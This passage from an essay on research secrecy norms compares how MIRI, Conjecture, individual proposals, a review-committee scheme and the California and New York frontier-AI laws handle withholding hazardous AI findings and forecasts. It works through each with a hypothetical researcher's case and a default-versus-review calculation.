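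But the policy may go too far the other way. The scientist, her institution, the central body and the funding agency can each in effect stop a project. If each wrongly stops a harmless one 10% of the time, independently of the others, together they stop 34%. Scientists also have reason to be too cautious, because one who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who abandons a harmless experiment faces no penalty. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology (now called ASM) complained that the definitions are so broad that they will impede the response to future outbreaks.

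It is too early to test that complaint. The government gave agencies until about 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and about 17 November to publish guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects it has flagged on hold until its own requirements are ready. Some scientists have therefore been waiting since May 2025 for a decision about their particular experiments. A blanket suspension is easy to write and apply, but most of the burden falls on harmless projects in the same category as dangerous ones.

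The new policy would cover an attempt to rebuild horsepox with federal money, but it wouldn't have stopped Evans. The United States Government acknowledges that controlling all such research would take further legislation, and an American law would not bind a Canadian laboratory. Funding rules would do even less to limit writing on AI strategy, because people can write essays without grants.

In 1974, a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming. This was easier to coordinate because few laboratories could do the work and most of the people involved could meet in one place. The AI researchers who might make hazardous discoveries are spread across competing companies, and some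 of them don't know that the others exist.

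## Written norms and how they have worked

No meeting like Asilomar has given AI researchers a common rule about what to publish. A few organisations and individuals have written rules for themselves or proposed them to others. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish some of their safety plans.

### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

MIRI announced the best-known of these rules in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in the *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Anyone who wanted to publish therefore had to make a case for it.

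The rule covered what Soares called "deconfusion", research that tries to replace vague ideas about how AI systems pursue goals with precise ones. He couldn't tell in advance whether such research would also help people build more powerful AI. He said it might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. This shows how large the errors in a calculation could be but doesn't make computers faster, so a result like that would be safe to publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Publishing that kind of result might bring dangerous AI closer, and it could take years to find out which kind MIRI had produced.

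Soares also thought secrecy would help researchers think. He and several colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that they hadn't yet judged safe or dangerous. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, people reported brainstorming more freely. Under the new rule they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. This argument applies even if none of the ideas is dangerous, because the fear that they might be is enough to hold researchers back. But the evidence for it is people's reports of feeling freer, which may not match how much they discovered.

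Soares expected the rule to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get feedback and raise money. He said MIRI would work hard to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but would probably suffer the full damage to feedback and fundraising. He worried less about withholding MIRI's insights from outsiders, because few of them had found its early work useful. His explanation mentions no committee, deadline or right of appeal. The rule was somewhat flexible in practice. One of its defenders said that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, it should be. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, joined MIRI on the understanding that his own research would stay public by default.

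If the researcher had worked at MIRI, she could have discussed X and Y with her colleagues but not published them. The rule was about research results, so it was unclear whether she could have published her predicted date.

### What became of the private research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its aim was to find a foundation for safe AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method used to train today's systems. He wasn't sure whether to blame how MIRI had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he didn't list secrecy as a possible cause.

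The failure of MIRI's private research is only weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research usually fails. It still counts against the 2018 argument that secrecy would speed up research, since MIRI gave slow progress as one of its reasons for losing hope. Secrecy also meant that an outsider who had the same idea in 2021 couldn't read the private work to find out where it had gone wrong.

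One hint that the researchers had been getting too little criticism comes from the pandemic, when many of them moved into shared houses in the countryside. MIRI reported that feedback became faster and people changed direction more often. The biggest change was the decision to move away from the private project. MIRI didn't connect this with secrecy, and living together changes many things besides how often people discuss their work.

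The funding shortage Soares had feared did not happen. By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, and it decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. More than two thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. A foundation that size can ask for a private briefing, which most small donors can't, so a secretive organisation without such a backer might do much worse.

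### Secrecy among colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she recalled that researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because an answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put them in touch with anyone doing something similar. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops.)

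Taylor left before Soares announced the 2018 rule, so her account is evidence about the informal secrecy that came before it. But she describes nearly the opposite of what the rule was supposed to achieve. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* praises the idea of one organisation where the best researchers can share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders, and complains that MIRI had not lived up to its potential as such a place.

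One reader of Taylor's account thought it was "nuts" to keep secrets from colleagues who already understood the danger. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies do this routinely, because anyone might leak, and telling people only what they need for their jobs limits the damage. This is a reason for organisations to divide up secrets, but an intelligence agency usually knows what it is trying to protect, while MIRI's researchers were still looking for ideas and nobody could know in advance which two people needed to talk.

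For the debate about AI strategy, the most important part of Taylor's account concerns a blog post in which she wanted to estimate when AI would be developed. Someone discouraged her from publishing it because, they said, a real conversation about the subject would make AI arrive sooner. She had no algorithm to reveal, and she later published similar forecasting work, inviting readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. A worry that began with technical secrets had spread to a forecast. In Taylor's position, the researcher would have had to withhold her date as well as X and Y. She would also have found it hard to complain, because Taylor says the restrictions made it difficult to talk about the restrictions.

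Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in 2017, which she attributed partly to spending more than a year among people who encouraged her to believe that a blog post could help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed this in a long comment. He blamed a different social circle, which he said encouraged drug use and distrust of psychiatrists, though he admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), where she noted that her original post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61 after his comment, while the comment had reached 382.

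The scores show whom readers found more convincing, but most of those readers had not witnessed the events. If Alexander's explanation is correct, it would weaken the claim that secrecy made Taylor ill, but not the evidence that someone had discouraged her from publishing a forecast.

### MIRI's turn to the public

In 2018 Soares stressed that MIRI's work was research, not outreach. But MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* said that the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

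MIRI said in its strategy update that it would share its view of the situation with a broad audience, especially where this could make a subject easier for others to discuss. Its end-of-year report described growing new teams, scaled-back ambitions for alignment research and a forthcoming book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025.

MIRI had changed its mind about what would help, and did not present any of this as an admission that the 2018 rule had been a mistake. A small group could in principle solve a technical problem in private, but negotiating an international halt requires telling other people why they should want one. An organisation can be secretive about techniques and open about strategy without contradicting itself. Taylor's experience is a good reason to write down which rule applies to each, because otherwise people may apply the stricter rule to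 both.

### Secret, private and public projects at Conjecture

Connor Leahy, who decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, which is much more detailed than MIRI's. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company.

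Conjecture's policy divides up secrets because they are less likely to leak when fewer people know them. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that everyone keeps them is 21% with thirty people and 77% with five. Conjecture therefore gives each project one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | How the project can become more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Every project member and the company's hazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
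| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another organisation | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and the company assumes it can't take the information back |

Leahy was the coordinator, so he had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and he had to justify refusing. A project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities would start as secret even if no one asked. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak had been deliberate, unless he was accused, in which case the next in line would decide. The staff would review the policy every three months, but no secret would expire on a fixed date.

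X and Y would clearly start as secret. Conjecture considers it hazardous even to reveal its interest in using a published technique to train networks faster, because this draws attention to the technique. The policy doesn't restrict forecasts as such, but everything related to a secret project is secret unless everyone who knows the secret agrees in writing to an exception, and even then the information becomes private rather than public. If the researcher's predicted date depended on X and Y, she could post it only if her whole team and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed.

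A unanimity rule can keep many harmless projects private. If each of a team's five members independently and wrongly objects to publishing 10% of the time, a harmless project stays private 41% of the time, even before anyone consults the outsiders. That rate could be acceptable for protecting capability insights, but it is far too high for a forecast that thousands of people could have made.

A reader objected that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to tell which ideas are hazardous. The policy gives five examples, such as code that trains networks faster, but otherwise leaves the decision to project leaders and the coordinator. This fault is less serious if nobody can list dangerous insights in advance, as advocates of case-by-case judgement argue. But it means two companies could adopt the same policy and treat the same idea in opposite ways. Conjecture planned to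 write clearer guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

Conjecture also considered how secrecy affects employees. It wanted people to be able to keep a secret without losing standing among their colleagues, and two staff members volunteered as confidants. It considered giving everyone at least some work they could discuss, but did not promise to. These are sensible responses to the kind of isolation Taylor described, although the policy also says the company should generally avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets.

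Conjecture hoped that publishing the policy would make the company accountable. But under its rules, people who don't need to know ideally shouldn't learn even how many secret projects exist. So outsiders can't find out how many secrets leaked, or how many harmless projects stayed secret for years. Conjecture could report these figures after a long delay, as governments sometimes release old files, but the policy doesn't require it.

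### Secrets that belong to somebody else

Company policies do little for researchers who talk to people at other organisations. The 2023 proposal *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* addresses this gap with a rule against repeating anything a colleague has called an exfohazard, even if that seems silly.

Researchers have very different theories of how AI could become dangerous, and most of those theories must be at least partly wrong. The argument is that if everyone feels free to repeat any idea their own theory treats as harmless, ideas that are dangerous according to the correct theory will get out too. If the researcher tells ten colleagues about X and Y, and each has a 30% chance of thinking the idea silly and repeating it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. If she expects this, she will talk only to people who already agree with her, and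 the field will split into groups that can't correct one another.

One critic thought the proposal gave third parties too much power, even with its exception for people who already knew the idea or discover it independently. The critic asked whether you would have to keep quiet if the researcher told you about her work and somebody unrelated considered it hazardous. The proposer said no, because only the person who told you can bind you. Under a more precise restatement of the rule, if someone who considers an idea hazardous tells you about it, and you wouldn't otherwise have known it before some time *t*, you must not share it before *t*.

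This is clear in theory, but nobody can observe *t*. A colleague who hears about X and Y may sincerely believe he would have thought of the combination within a month, since many ideas look obvious once explained. The proposal also acknowledges that hearing an idea could help someone rediscover it, and that he might then wrongly think he is free to share it. The listener judges his own case, and neither side has anyone to appeal to.

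Under this rule, a colleague who thinks X and Y won't work can't publish a post explaining why. He can tell the researcher privately, and he can speak freely if he had already tried the combination himself. The rule also applies to strategy if the speaker considers a strategic idea hazardous. But it restricts only what people learned from others, so it would not have stopped Taylor from publishing a forecast she had worked out herself. In this respect it is much less restrictive than the secrecy she described.

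Several readers thought the proposal was just the ordinary custom of keeping other people's secrets. Its author answered that people accept that they need a friend's permission to repeat something that embarrasses her, but whether an idea is dangerous is a question of fact, so people who disagree about the danger may feel entitled to ignore a request to keep it secret. That is a good reason to write the custom down. It is hard to measure whether doing so has worked, because other people see nothing when the rule is followed.

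### Kosoy's scales

Kosoy wanted shared guidelines because individual researchers would otherwise have to settle these questions alone. She also thought organisations needed to coordinate, since policies that are each reasonable can produce a bad outcome together. When a commenter argued against fixing a policy in advance, she suggested three scales to help people examine each result.

| What the scale measures | From least to most worrying |
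|---|---|
| Progress towards something that transformative AI still lacks | Clearly not enough; perhaps enough; plausibly a full solution |
| Concreteness | An abstract idea; an impractical method; a practical method |
| Originality | A combination of ideas in the field; an improvement on one; an application of an idea from elsewhere; something completely unexpected |

The combination of X and Y would get mixed scores on Kosoy's scales. It might overcome an important obstacle, and it could be practical if developers already use both techniques. But it combines ideas from within the field, so it belongs at the bottom of the originality scale. Kosoy didn't say how to weigh the scales against each other. A simple rule against publishing untried combinations would forbid publishing this one, whereas someone who gave originality the most weight might publish it because other people will soon have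 the same idea.

Kosoy herself pointed out another difficulty with the scales. To use the progress scale, people need a list of what AI still lacks, and developers might learn from that list what to work on. Keeping the guidelines secret would avoid this, but then researchers couldn't easily debate them or pass them on. The scales also measure only technical results. An essay that persuades a government to race might score zero for progress towards AI and still do a lot of harm.

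One researcher replied that the field needed "guidance, options, and resources" more than a policy. A website's moderators can enforce a policy on their own site, but authors who disagree with it will publish somewhere else. Kosoy agreed that any policy would have to be voluntary and proposed that people who pledged to follow it would earn more trust and might get to see unpublished work. This would give careful researchers a reason to join, but it wouldn't influence people who don't want access. A less ambitious suggestion in the same discussion was a page of articles and a list of trusted people willing to give confidential advice. The list would help the researcher find the readers she needs before deciding about X and Y.

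Another commenter objected that AI safety researchers shouldn't decide what to withhold without consulting the wider AI research community. Kosoy answered that she wanted to withhold things from that very community, because she thought most of its work was harmful. Her position is consistent, but a norm that excludes most AI researchers can't bind most of the people who might publish X and Y. The same problem arises when an organisation makes its staff consult each other because, as another reply observed, the least cautious organisation, rather than the least cautious person, then decides for everyone.

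The discussion of Kosoy's post did not produce an agreed set of guidelines, but the post may have had some indirect influence. Two years later, Conjecture thanked her and others for comments on its policy, which includes the outside consultation her post had asked about.

### A review committee with a public log

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes the most complete procedure so far. Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, wanted researchers to publish by default the data, code and tests behind claims that AI systems are safe, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive material. His procedure is meant to stop researchers from using those exceptions to hide anything inconvenient.

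Each proposal to withhold something goes to a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer. Claims that justify releasing a system or making a governance decision need review by a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

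The committee has to answer five questions in writing.

- Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
- How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be?
- Could redaction, or sharing only with vetted people, reduce the danger?
- How much will the researchers release, and to whom?
- On what date, or under what condition, will somebody reconsider the decision?

If an answer is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. This puts the burden of justification on the person who wants secrecy, whereas MIRI put it on the person who wanted to publish.

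The committee then signs a public log that lists the kinds of material withheld, the level of access and the date for reconsidering the restriction. Outsiders can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the date has passed. A challenge goes to a new committee, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the original decision. None of the other procedures gives outsiders so much power. This one would also have helped with several earlier problems, because Alice would have her reviewer, Bob would know who the reviewer was, and material would not stay secret forever because nobody remembered to release it.

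The log can also reveal restricted information. If the researcher brings X and Y to a committee, the entry might read "training method", followed by the signature of an expert known for work on X, and a rival could learn a lot from that. Navaie thinks that publishing that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, won't defeat the restriction. This is probably true of a large batch of test results, but much less certain for an idea that fits in one sentence. A committee could group several decisions into one entry or delay the entry, but either would make its work harder to check.

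The proposal applies to research that claims to make AI safer, so it would not automatically cover X and Y. It would cover them if they appeared in a paper on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It would not cover a general forecast, but the researcher could still follow its procedure by publishing her date and most of her reasons, logging that she had withheld one technical consideration, and promising to reconsider in a year.

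Navaie published the proposal in July 2026 and describes its use by journals, funders and laboratories as something still to come. He treats adoption as a coordination problem, because whoever goes first takes on burdens that competitors avoid. His evidence concerns parts of the proposal other than its committees, so it doesn't show whether they would make good decisions. Two raters who scored eight alignment papers against his wider set of principles agreed fairly closely. In a pilot study of ten papers, he found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The pilot is small and he scored it alone, but it suggests that the outside review he wants would be a big change.

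### Laws that require publication

California has made some disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they would respond to a serious incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.

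A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Act limits the duty to explain because of Alice's problem, which is that a full explanation could reveal the secret. But having to give a reason should still make it harder for a company to hide a passage to protect its profits while implying that the passage is dangerous, because the Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

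The developer initially decides what to redact. California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but ordinary readers have no right to appeal redactions, and redactions don't expire. The Act also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. A secrecy agreement can't lawfully prevent such reports. This partly addresses the trap that Taylor described, although the Act would not have applied to MIRI because it did not train frontier models.

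New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version allowed redactions for similar reasons, and to protect the privacy of employees and customers. It also required developers to show state officials the text on request, with only the redactions that federal law demanded, so officials could have checked whether a redaction was justified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

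Neither law would make anyone publish X and Y, or make the researcher disclose her date. A company that had trained a model with the combination would have to summarise the model's risks but not explain the method. However, the frameworks are a form of AI strategy, since they set out what a company plans to do if its systems become dangerous. The laws therefore require the organisations whose strategies matter most to be open about strategy, without making them reveal technical secrets.

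It is too early to know how well this works. California's Act has been in force for nine months, and several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before it passed, so those frameworks are weak evidence of the Act's effect. Better evidence would be the attorney general challenging a redaction, or a company dropping one because it couldn't give a lawful reason for it.

### Defaults and individual review

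The exfohazard proposal and the two laws largely specify the outcome. Under the proposal a listener keeps quiet, under the laws a company publishes its framework, and judgement matters mainly in borderline cases. Conjecture and Navaie set procedures and leave the decision to the people involved. MIRI set a default but said little about how to make exceptions, and Kosoy offered help with making the judgement.

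| Norm | What happens if nobody makes a decision | Who can challenge secrecy | Whether it covers AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2018) | The result stays private | Staff, informally | Not explicitly, though earlier secrecy reached forecasts |
| Conjecture (2022) | A project that might improve capabilities stays secret | Staff | Only where it relates to a secret project |
| Exfohazard proposal (2023) | The listener keeps quiet | Nobody, though independent discovery ends the duty | Yes, if the speaker considers it hazardous |
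| Kosoy's scales (2020) | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Navaie's committee (2026) | The material becomes public | Anyone, through a public channel | Only claims about making AI safer |
| California's Act (2025) | The framework becomes public | The attorney general | Yes, for large developers' safety plans |

Any norm that combines a default with individual review depends heavily on the default, because reviewers can't examine everything. Suppose an organisation produces 100 results a year, five of them hazardous, and has time to review 20 chosen at random. On average, the other 80 will include four hazardous results and 76 harmless ones. The organisation will withhold the 76 harmless results if its default is secrecy, or release the four hazardous ones if its default is publication. Secrecy is the better default only if releasing a hazardous result does more than 19 times as much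 harm as withholding a harmless one.

For capability insights, a ratio of 19 is not a high threshold, and MIRI and Conjecture may well have been right to think their work met it. The proportion of timeline forecasts that are hazardous is surely much lower. If it were one in a thousand, releasing a hazardous forecast would have to do 999 times as much harm as releasing a harmless one does good.

Reviewers may also be able to pick out the results that look dangerous. If the 20 they examined included four of the five hazardous ones, the remaining 80 would contain one hazardous result and 79 harmless ones. The ratio of harmless to hazardous results, and with it the bar for secrecy, would rise from 19 to 79. But if the most dangerous results look as harmless as the transformer paper did in 2017, reviewers will do little better than chance.
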